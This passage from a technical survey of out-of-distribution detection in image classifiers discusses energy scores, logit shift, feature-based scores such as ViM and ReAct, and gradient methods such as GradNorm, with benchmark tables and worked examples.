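The other probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, so their squares sum to at most (1 − p_y)². The change is therefore positive whenever p_y is between one half and 1. In this simplified picture, training raises the energy score of a correctly classified image. In a real network the images share weights, so a training step on one image also changes the logits of others, including images the network never sees in training. The argument does not guarantee that OOD images end up with lower energy scores.

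A gradient step on the logits to reduce the classification loss raises the correct logit by exactly as much as it lowers the others in total, so the mean logit does not change. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, call the underlying problem logit shift. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the classification unchanged but can move the energy score up or down by any amount. In principle, a network could add a different constant for every image, with the same predictions and the same training loss, and so produce any ranking by energy or MaxLogit. For the same reason, the classification loss alone does not imply Liu and colleagues' further claim that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs. The level of the logits does help detection in the networks people train, but this is an empirical finding.

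Yang and colleagues found a practical case of the problem in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. An earlier detector averaged each node's energy score with those of its neighbours, so a few extreme scores could distort the scores of a whole neighbourhood. To prevent this, they added two terms to the training loss that keep the size and the sum of the logits similar across nodes. On the citation network Cora, with OOD data made by altering the links, FPR95 fell from 73.15% to 25.63%.

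The level of the logits can also differ between classes. Guarrera and colleagues found that the distribution of the largest logit in CIFAR classifiers depended on the predicted class. A single threshold then rejects far more ID images in some classes than in others, so the overall false-alarm rate changes with the mix of classes. They therefore use a separate threshold for each predicted class. *TriScore* (2026) instead subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID data, before computing the energy score.

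### The original results for energy

Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on the same Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN scenes | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 scenes | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
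| SVHN house numbers | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

FPR95 fell on every dataset, by 18 points on average. The resulting average was slightly better than ODIN's 35.71%, without any settings to choose. AUROC rose by only about one point, with gains on the four scene datasets and losses on SVHN and Textures.

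For a network trained on CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN scenes, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five sets it fell by about 2 points on average, and on SVHN the energy score did slightly worse than MSP.

### Why FPR95 can fall so far while AUROC barely moves

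FPR95 depends on a threshold set by a few low-scoring ID images, whereas AUROC counts every ID-OOD pair of images equally. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, express a change in AUROC, when there are no ties, as the share of pairs that a new score newly ranks correctly minus the share that it newly ranks incorrectly.

In a hypothetical test set of twenty ID images and ten OOD images, the old score ranks two ambiguous ID images below all ten OOD images and the other eighteen above them. It puts 20 of the 200 ID-OOD pairs in the wrong order, so AUROC is 90%. Accepting 95% of the ID images, or nineteen of the twenty, requires a threshold low enough to include one of the ambiguous images. That threshold also accepts every OOD image, so FPR95 is 100%.

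Now suppose that a new score ranks the two ambiguous images above all the OOD images, which corrects 20 pairs. It also ranks three OOD images above ten of the ordinary ID images, which puts 30 pairs in the wrong order. AUROC falls to 85%. The other seven OOD images are below every ID image, so the threshold that accepts nineteen ID images now excludes them, and FPR95 falls to 30%.

Something similar probably happened on SVHN and Textures. Ambiguous CIFAR-10 images have the lowest MSP and so set its threshold. The energy score does not penalise ambiguity, so its threshold can be stricter. But with the energy score, some textures and house numbers, presumably those with large logits, ranked above ID images in the middle of the ranking.

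The energy score's large improvement in FPR95 is not consistent, even on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested six OOD sets, three of which Liu and colleagues had also used. Average FPR95 was 37.17% for MSP and 48.25% for energy, while AUROC was almost equal at 89.83% and 90.00%. On SVHN, energy raised FPR95 from MSP's 25.80% to 35.15%, whereas it had lowered FPR95 by 13 points on Liu and colleagues' network. MaxLogit's average FPR95 was 48.23%, almost the same as energy's, as expected with only ten classes.

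### Training the gap into the network

Liu and colleagues also used energy as a training objective, for cases where a collection of unrelated images is available. They continued training the classifier on its usual data and added two penalties. With S for the energy score, the extra loss is

max(0, 23 − S_ID)² + max(0, S_outlier − 5)²

averaged over each kind of image and multiplied by 0.1. The values 23 and 5 are the margins they chose for CIFAR-10. An ID image with a score of 11.19 would contribute 139 before the weighting, and an outlier with a score of 7.11 would contribute 4.5. Both penalties vanish once the ID scores are above 23 and the outlier scores below 5. Because the penalties depend on the level of the logits, they supply the constraint that the classification loss lacks.

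The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of web images, excluding any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Ten passes through the training data took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.32%. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the network to give uniform softmax probabilities on outliers, reached 8.53% with the same data. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 47.55%, compared with 58.10% for Outlier Exposure. Classification error stayed close to 5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

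These gains are much larger than those from changing the score, but the method is no longer post-hoc. Its benefit also varies with the OOD images. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 85.82% to 28.97% on SVHN, but only from 79.47% to 64.83% on shrunk LSUN scenes. The margins must also be adjusted to the network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of detectors for plant diseases, derives them from the original classifier's energies on ID and OOD validation images.

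### Adding, ignoring or subtracting the other logits

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe MSP, MaxLogit and energy as three ways of treating the logits other than the largest. High values among them lower MSP, leave MaxLogit unchanged and raise the energy score. Which treatment works best depends on the network. They measured FPR95 for three networks trained on ImageNet:

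| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

MSP's subtraction can remove noise as well as useful signal, because the level it subtracts may vary between images for reasons unrelated to whether they are ID.

Shijo and colleagues sort each image's logits by size and test how well the logit at each rank separates training images from artificial OOD examples. They make these examples by blending pairs of training images and by sampling unusual feature vectors. Their score, ATLI, puts the logits on a common scale, then starts from the largest and adds or subtracts the average of the most useful others. They report an FPR95 6.73% below MaxLogit's on ImageNet. The set-up stage requires 100,000 training images, which a user who has only downloaded the network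 may not have.

Generalised entropy, or GEN, goes back to the softmax probabilities. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define the score as

GEN(x) = −Σ p_i^γ (1 − p_i)^γ

where the sum runs over the M largest probabilities. They set γ to 0.1 and, for ImageNet, M to 100. The small exponent makes the score sensitive to tiny probabilities: one of 0.5 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and one of 0.001 still contributes 0.50. An output that gives slightly raised probabilities to dozens of classes thus gets a much lower score than one that concentrates on a single class, even if MSP is nearly the same. Leaving out the smallest probabilities prevents random variation among hundreds of irrelevant classes from dominating the sum.

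Averaging Liu, Lochman and Zach's results over six ImageNet networks and four OOD sets gives an AUROC of 85.7% for GEN, 83.1% for ordinary entropy, 81.9% for MaxLogit, 81.6% for MSP and 80.1% for energy. They put GEN's gain over earlier post-hoc scores at 3.5 points or more. GEN discards the level just as MSP does, so A and B tie at −1.55 and C comes last at −2.48. It still beats MaxLogit and energy on average, which suggests that much of MSP's weakness comes from using one probability and ignoring the pattern of the rest. On a Vision Transformer, however, energy's AUROC was 0.6 points higher than GEN's, and on the BiT network GEN's FPR95 was worse than MSP's. They also note that evaluating directly on the test sets does not suit real applications. On SUN and Places, which they used as completely unseen data, GEN's margin over other post-hoc scores was 1%.

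LogitGap, the score that Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the largest logit minus the average of the others:

LogitGap(x) = f_max − (sum of the other logits) / (C − 1)

A and B both score 7 and C scores 1.5. This formula equals C/(C − 1) times the difference between the largest logit and the mean of all logits, where C is now the number of classes, so it ranks inputs exactly as ODIN's temperature step does when T is very large. Liang, Hou and colleagues state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of the softmax score once the temperature exceeds 2(C − 1). At such temperatures the two scores usually rank inputs almost identically, so the theorem is of little use for comparing LogitGap with MSP at T = 1.

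LogitGap's new feature is that it averages only over the N largest logits, because the smallest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD images. By default N is 20% of the number of classes, but it can also be chosen using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples made from them. The main tests used CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. With ImageNet's classes and three difficult OOD sets, average FPR95 was 75.18% for LogitGap, 77.47% for MaxLogit, 78.83% for the softmax score and 81.61% for energy. On the CIFAR-10 network described above, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 34.91% and an AUROC of 90.62%, compared with 37.17% and 89.83% for MSP.

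*ExCeL* (2023) uses the order of the classes below the top one instead of their logit values. For ID images of a given class, the runners-up tend to be the same few classes, whereas for OOD images their order is less predictable. The score combines the largest logit with a measure of how typical the ranking is for the predicted class, as learned from training images. In a comparison with twenty-one post-hoc methods on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was consistently among the five best on combined near-OOD and far-OOD results.

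## What the logits can and cannot say about an input

All the scores so far are combinations of the logits alone, so how well they can work depends on what the logits contain. Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim for the logits, describing the energy score as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. If they are right, a threshold on the energy score flags exactly the inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, and there is little reason to look beyond the logits.

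### Is the energy score a log density?

The claim builds on an earlier idea. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised joint probability of the input and the class:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for the input alone. Its logarithm contains the energy score at T = 1:

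log p(x) = Energy(x) − log Z

This is the Gibbs form. Computing Z would require summing the exponentials of the logits over all possible inputs, which is infeasible for images. But Z is the same for every input, so it does not affect their ranking.

The argument so far only defines a density. The definition applies to any network with finite Z, including one with random weights, and the density is a property of the model rather than the data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) proves that the energy is linear in the log-likelihood of this "model-implied" density, which follows directly from the formula. The paper also assumes that typical inputs have low energy, which requires the model's density to resemble that of the data.

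Liu and colleagues' explanation, that training raises the energy score of ID data, does not follow from the classification loss alone. As the previous section noted, the loss does not fix the common level of the logits. Its derivative with respect to a constant added to all of them is the sum of the softmax probabilities minus 1, which is zero. For example, subtracting 7 from each of input A's logits gives (3, −3, −5). The loss is still 0.003, but the energy score falls from 10 to 3, below the 8 of the OOD input B.

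Grathwohl and colleagues call the common level of the logits an extra degree of freedom. They split the joint log-likelihood into log p(x) + log p(y | x). Ordinary classification training improves only the second term, so they added a separate training objective to make the first meaningful.

*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a counterexample in which the data come from known Gaussian distributions, one per class, with the same covariance. In the simplest case, there are two classes, x is a single number, the means are 2 and −2, and both variances are 1. One correct set of logits is −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. Adding x²/2 to both gives 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which is what a linear layer would compute. Both sets of logits give the same class probabilities but different energy scores.

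| x | True density, relative to x = 2 | Probability of class 1 | Energy, quadratic logits | Energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 1.0000 | −8.00 | 10.00 |

The energy score computed from the quadratic logits equals the log density up to a constant, but the linear logits give the highest score in the table to the point at 6, where data almost never occur. Both classifiers are perfect, and further classification training would not favour one over the other.

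Morteza and Li then built the GEM score on the quadratic version, fitting one Gaussian per class to the feature vectors of the training images. On the networks from the energy paper, GEM had a lower average FPR95 than energy for CIFAR-100 (57.03% vs. 73.60%) but a higher one for CIFAR-10 (37.21% vs. 33.01%). A score with a sound density argument can therefore still do worse, either because real features are not Gaussian or because density is not quite the right quantity for detection.

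### What training does to the level of the logits

The loss leaves the common level free, but a network cannot set it separately for each image, because all images pass through the same last layer. The mean logit is the average of the weight vectors w_c multiplied by the features h, plus the average of the constants b_c. For one training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_c is

(p_c − t_c) · h

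where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the p_c and the t_c sum to 1, so these gradients add up to zero over the classes, and a plain gradient step leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, then pulls that sum towards zero. After long training of this kind, the mean logit should be almost the same for every input. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight, do not preserve the sum exactly.)

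In such a network, MaxLogit and energy depend almost entirely on the gaps between the logits, as the softmax probabilities do. Their advantage over MSP must then come from how they change with the gaps. MSP is close to 1 for any large gap, so it is nearly the same for a gap of 8 as for one of 12, whereas MaxLogit and energy keep rising. Pairs like A and B, with the same gaps but different mean logits, should be rare. They differ in the shared feature h0, which has a weight of 1 for all three classes, and weight decay would gradually remove that common weight.

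Comparing ODIN with MaxLogit indirectly tests whether the mean logit varies much between inputs. At a high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the mean logit, so it should perform almost exactly like MaxLogit if the mean hardly varies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested both scores on six ImageNet networks in *ViM*, and their average AUROCs never differed by more than 0.4 points.

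None of this makes the density claim true. If the energy score is a function of the gaps, it is a function of the class probabilities, and inputs with similar class probabilities can have very different densities. In the Gaussian example, the linear classifier's weights of 2 and −2 already sum to zero, yet its energy score still rises as x moves away from the data.

A better defence of the energy score is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features, and hence smaller gaps, which is the tendency Pearce and colleagues used to explain MSP. The best evidence comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on shifted data. They measured the shift by training a small separate model to tell the shifted data from the training data. The easier this was, the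 closer the classifiers' outputs came to a constant equal to the frequency of each class in the training data, which is the best prediction one could make without seeing the input.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, while rotating the images or adding noise. A layer's weights respond strongly to some directions in its input and weakly to others, and training images produce activations that lie mostly in the strong directions. As the images became less familiar, a smaller share of their activations lay in those directions, so the signal shrank from layer to layer and each layer's constants increasingly determined the output. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant prediction.

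The energy score can work without measuring density. If the features of an OOD image shrink towards zero, its logits approach the constants b_c, and its energy score approaches log(exp(b_1) + … + exp(b_C)). A confidently recognised ID image has a much larger top logit, so its score is higher.

But the explanation has gaps. Most of the shifts Kang and colleagues studied change the appearance of known classes, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, and most work on OOD detection counts those images as ID. Their theoretical analysis covers a simplified type of ReLU network, and they found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports a similar tendency in feature norms. ID features tend to lie further from the origin than OOD features, and also closer to the weight vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature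 Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the large norms to cross-entropy training but warns that unrecognisable images can also activate a network strongly. Only testing can show how often that happens with the OOD images in a particular application.

### Would a true density be enough?

Grathwohl and colleagues came closest to testing how well the energy score would detect OOD inputs if it equaled the log density. Their extra objective trains the density directly by raising the energy score of real images and lowering that of images generated from the model itself. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers from SVHN as the OOD data, the resulting log density had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 89% for MSP from the same network and 93% for MSP from an ordinary classifier. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the log density did better than the ordinary classifier's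 MSP, with 75% against 62%.

Other density models do far worse. Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly, had an AUROC of 5% on the same house numbers, so it nearly always gave them a higher density than the photographs it was trained on. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) found that, on most datasets, energy-based models trained as density estimators did not inherently outperform other density estimators at this task.

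An input can have a high density without being typical. In a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies far from it because there is much more volume further out. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also tried the size of the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, because they expected the density to change quickly around an isolated peak. For energy-based models, this score worked much better than the density itself.

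*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation. Consider a classifier that has to distinguish ID images from an equal number of uniform noise images. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the noise has a density of 1 everywhere, so the ideal classifier gives an image the ID probability p(x) / (p(x) + 1), where p(x) is the density of ID images. This probability rises with p(x), so ranking images by density is equivalent to ranking them by how likely they are to be ID images rather than noise. That ranking is not much help in detecting a photograph of an unknown animal, which also looks more like the training data than like noise.

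They use a similar argument to identify what the energy score measures after training with outliers. Liu and colleagues' extra loss, described in the previous section, pushes the score S above 23 for ID images and below 5 for outliers. Suppose that a fraction q of the times an image x turns up in this training, it comes from the ID data, and otherwise from the outliers. The expected penalty for a score between 5 and 23 is

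q · (23 − S)² + (1 − q) · (S − 5)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives S = 5 + 18q. The network can reach this value without changing its class probabilities, because adding a constant to all the logits does not change the classification loss. The theorem depends on this freedom to shift the logits, which also undermines the density claim.

A binary classifier trained to separate ID images from outliers would ideally output q. Since S increases with q, the two methods have the same optimum and rank images in the same order. Energy training with outliers therefore estimates how common an image is in the ID data relative to the chosen outliers. This result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and web photographs from OpenImages as outliers.

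| Method | Mean FPR95, seven OOD sets | FPR95, CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | 53.0% | 60.4% |
| Energy training with outliers | 18.6% | 65.6% |
| ID/outlier discriminator, sharing a network with a classifier | 19.6% | 77.5% |

The two trained methods perform similarly on average, as the theorem suggests. Both are worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than most of the outliers do. Multiplying the discriminator's output by the largest class probability lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 58.8%, so the class probabilities contain information that the comparison with outliers misses.

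### Far from the data, confidence has no limit

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network makes the largest logit's lead over the others grow without limit, which drives the softmax confidence to 1. The exceptions are rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit. The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU activations and ordinary pooling. The proof relies on the scaled input eventually staying in a single region where the logits are linear. This happens because these regions are finite in number and convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it.

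ODIN divides the logits by a fixed temperature, which only slows this growth, so it has the same problem. A detector that only requires a minimum confidence will accept such inputs. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method operating on the classifier's output can identify them as OOD, but this goes a little too far, since a detector could also reject scores much higher than any seen on ID data.

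The theorem concerns only the gaps between logits, so its implications for their size are less direct. If two logits change at rates of −1 and −2, the confidence tends to 1 while the largest logit and the energy score fall without limit, and the energy score would flag the input. The argument about the last layer makes this case unlikely. When the mean logit is the same for every input, the logits' rates of change must average zero, so the largest rate is positive and both MaxLogit and energy rise without limit. For unbounded inputs, the constant Z would then be infinite and the model-implied density would not exist.

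The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. The bounds on pixel values prevent unlimited scaling, but they do not rule out confident errors. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network. MSP's AUROC on the resulting images was 3.5%.

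The growth comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose activations fade as an input moves away from the stored training examples. All the logits then approach zero, so every class gets a probability close to 1/C. For ReLU networks, they propose training on altered noise images and penalising confidence on them. For CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC on that kind of noise to 99.9%. Scaling an input could still produce 99.9% confidence, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

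Hein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues observed because the two results concern different inputs. The theorem is about making a fixed pattern ever larger, whereas the inputs in Kang and colleagues' case change in pattern but stay roughly the same overall size. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes inputs of bounded length. An OOD photograph in a normal pixel range is closer to their case, although the altered noise shows that the same range also contains images that behave quite differently.

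### What the last layer discards

The limits so far concern how training sets the logits. A different limit is that the last layer usually turns many features into fewer logits, and some differences between feature vectors disappear on the way. In the small three-class classifier, consider a new input D:

| Input | Features h | Logits | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | (2, 8, 2, 0) | (10, 4, 2) | 12 |
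| D | (0, 10, 4, 2) | (10, 4, 2) | 16 |

A and D have the same logits, so any score computed only from the logits is the same for both. Going from A to D lowers h0 by 2 and raises each of the other three features by 2, and these changes cancel in each logit h0 + h_c. The directions in which features can change without affecting any logit form the null space of the last layer. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

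The argument is weaker for networks with fewer features than classes, such as some Vision Transformers, because their logits can in principle determine the whole feature vector. A score like MSP or energy still loses information when it reduces the logits to one number, but that loss comes from the score, not the last layer.

The discarded directions may help with detection. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier score, NuSA, which measures what share of a feature vector's length lies outside the null space. On BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, NuSA separated ID images from textures with an AUROC of 95.50%. Among the scores they tested that use only logits or probabilities, the best reached 86.92%.

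### ViM: adding the unusual part of the features

Wang and colleagues' own score, ViM (short for "virtual-logit matching"), combines this kind of information with the logits. It works as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants b_c drop out of the logits.
2. Using the features of 200,000 training images, find the directions along which those features are largest overall. For networks with more than 1,500 features, ViM keeps 1,000 directions.
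3. For a new image, measure the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside these directions. This length is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that on training images it is on average as large as the largest logit.
5. Treat the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The softmax probability of that class indicates how likely the image is to be OOD.

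With the sign reversed so that higher means more ID, this ranks images in the same way as

Energy(x) − α · residual(x)

Suppose the only direction left out in step 2 is the one that doesn't affect the small classifier's logits. The residual is then 4 for A and 8 for D. With α = 2.5, A scores 10 − 10 = 0 and D scores 10 − 20 = −10, so ViM separates two inputs that have the same value on every logit score. In a real network, the training features determine the residual directions, which can include some that affect the logits and miss parts of the last layer's null space.

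The table shows AUROC on the BiT network. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that people checked one by one, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool detectors.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual alone | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.09% | 97.66% | 98.92% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59% | 81.57% | 83.87% |
| OpenImage-O | 84.77% | 80.58% | 91.54% |
| iNaturalist | 84.47% | 76.76% | 89.30% |
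| Average | 78.48% | 84.14% | 90.91% |

The residual does much better than energy on textures and worse on plants, and ViM, which combines them, beats both on every set. This is good evidence that the features contain useful information the energy score misses. ViM gains least over energy on iNaturalist, whose images have the smallest average residual of the four sets, and two other scores in the comparison did better than ViM there. ViM also needs a large sample of training images, which MSP and energy do not.

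Using features can also introduce new errors. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average, adjusting for how features normally vary. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that for one modern transformer, this distance depends strongly on the feature norm for both ID and OOD images. Many OOD images have small feature norms, so they appear close to the known classes and the detector accepts them. To correct this, the paper scales all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances.

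### ReAct: limiting unusually large activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, cap the features before computing the logits. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found that the average activation was similar across features for ID images but varied much more for OOD images, where a few features had very high averages. Those few can produce a large logit on their own. ReAct replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, c), then computes the logits and the energy score as usual. The limit c is the 90th percentile of activations on ID data.

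When ReAct caps each feature at 8, input A in the small classifier keeps its features and its energy score of 10.00. Input D's features become (0, 8, 4, 2), its logits become (8, 4, 2), and its energy score drops to 8.02. ReAct can therefore separate the two inputs even though its final score uses only logits, because it changes the features before the last layer discards any information.

Clipping also stops the logits from growing without limit, as they do in Hein and colleagues' theorem. When every feature lies between 0 and c, no logit can exceed c times the sum of its positive weights, plus its constant. The clipped network still divides the input space into flat-sided regions, but far out along a path every growing feature has reached the limit, and the logits stop changing. This violates the theorem's condition that no two classes' logits change at the same rates throughout a region.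 Confidence on such inputs can still be high, but it no longer has to approach 1.

On that ResNet-50, ReAct reduced energy's average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 58.41% to 31.43% by clipping features at the 90th percentile. Clipping at the 99th percentile gave 44.57%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.62%, which is worse than not clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise rather than the test sets. Clipping at that level lowers classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying with the original features and using the clipped ones only for detection.

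Not every network has the activation pattern that ReAct relies on. When Wang and colleagues applied ReAct to RepVGG, another convolutional network, with the activation limit at the 99th percentile, average AUROC was 49.14%, about the level of chance, compared with 76.38% for the energy score.

A and D have identical logits, which proves that information is lost but doesn't show which input is more likely to be OOD. In the examples above, ViM and ReAct both give D the lower score, because its features are unusual or unusually large. GradNorm multiplies a measure of the softmax output by the feature norm, which is 12 for A and 16 for D, so it ranks D as the more familiar input.

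## GradNorm and the weight-gradient method before it

Each training step computes a gradient for every weight in the network. The gradient's size depends partly on how badly the output fits the label. Several groups, including Huang and colleagues with GradNorm, have computed the same kind of gradient in a trained classifier and used its size to judge whether a single test image is out-of-distribution.

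### Weight gradients without a label

In training, a loss compares the output with the correct label. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight w, and the optimiser moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η · ∂loss/∂w

A test image has no label, so a detector needs a stand-in target to compute a loss. It then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and records the gradient's size without updating them. That size times the learning rate η is the distance the weights would move in one training step towards the stand-in target on this image alone.

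The size of the gradient depends on the target as well as the image. In the formula from the previous section, (p_c − t_c) · h, the stand-in now supplies the target t_c for each class, and changing the target can turn a large gradient into a small one.

The network's predicted class is an obvious stand-in for the true label. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, reasoned that a large gradient for the predicted class means the network would have to relearn a lot if its prediction were true. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and compared correctly classified digits with three kinds of OOD images. The Euclidean norm of the gradient did slightly worse than MSP on all three, with an AUROC of 87.27% against 87.62% for handwritten letters, 98.34% against 99.13% for shrunken grey CIFAR-10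 photographs, and 91.05% against 92.95% for noise. A regression that combined output entropy with gradient measurements from every layer reached 89.34% on the letters, about one point more than entropy alone.

The formula for the last layer may explain why the gain was so small. With the predicted class as the target, the absolute values |p_c − t_c| add up to 2(1 − MSP), so the gradient carries mostly the same information as MSP. The features also affect the gradient, but in the wrong direction, because ID images tend to have larger features, which make their gradients larger and the images look less familiar.

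### Lee and AlRegib's trained detector

An ordinary label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, instead used a list of ones, a label that no training image has, as if the image belonged to every class at once. They argue that a network already has suitable features for a familiar image and would only have to connect them to the all-ones label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

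Their method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and take the logits.
2. Compute the binary cross-entropy between the logits and the all-ones target. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it turns each logit into a probability on its own with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−f_c)), instead of using the softmax.
3. Backpropagate the loss through the whole network. For each layer's weights, and separately for its constants, add up the squared gradients.
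4. Collect these sums in a list, and feed the list to a small two-layer network that decides whether the image is ID or OOD.

As a first check, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on handwritten digits and plotted the gradient sizes from several layers. The digits had much smaller gradients than photographs did, although the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values for digits and photographs overlapped. However, the plots show averages per class, which separate more cleanly than single images do.

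The table shows the AUROC of the full method on ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis column is for the full version of that score, which alters the input and combines several layers.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Lee and AlRegib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.30% | 94.93% | 97.10% | 99.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.06% | 91.86% | 99.68% | 93.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.79% | 94.48% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
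| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.50% | 81.49% | 95.05% | 99.79% |

The small detector's AUROC of 99.84% is close to perfect, but it was trained on the kind of image it was meant to detect. For each pair of datasets, Lee and AlRegib pooled the gradients of ID and OOD images, then used 40% for training, 40% for validation and 20% for testing. The detector for house numbers was therefore trained on gradients from thousands of house-number images. Huang and colleagues object that this approach can overfit to the test data and does not suit settings where the OOD inputs are unknown in advance. Shafaei and colleagues had already shown that this kind of test can be misleading.

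For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues retrained the detector with uniform noise in place of the OOD data. Its FPR95 averaged 70.15% across the four OOD sets for ImageNet, compared with 54.70% for GradNorm. It did better than GradNorm on Textures (43.39% against 61.42%) and worse on the other three.

In a later paper from Lee and AlRegib's group, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) tested how well the detector transfers. They trained it on one kind of adversarial image and tested it on six others. AUROC was between 90% and 98% for five of them. For the sixth, photographic negatives, it was 60.50%, compared with 90.15% for a detector trained on negatives. Even with OOD examples in training, the method had trouble when the OOD classes were similar to the in-distribution ones. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100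 images as the OOD set, the method's AUROC was 85.78%, below MSP's 87.71%.

### GradNorm as an algorithm

Huang and colleagues dropped the trained detector and used the size of a gradient directly as the score. Their target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the probability 1/C. GradNorm has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network to obtain the feature vector h, the logits and the softmax probabilities.
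2. Compute the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the softmax output, which grows as the output moves away from uniform.
3. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights of the last layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of all the entries of the gradient.

A higher sum means the image is more likely to be ID. The user needs no OOD examples or training images, and the temperature T normally stays at 1.

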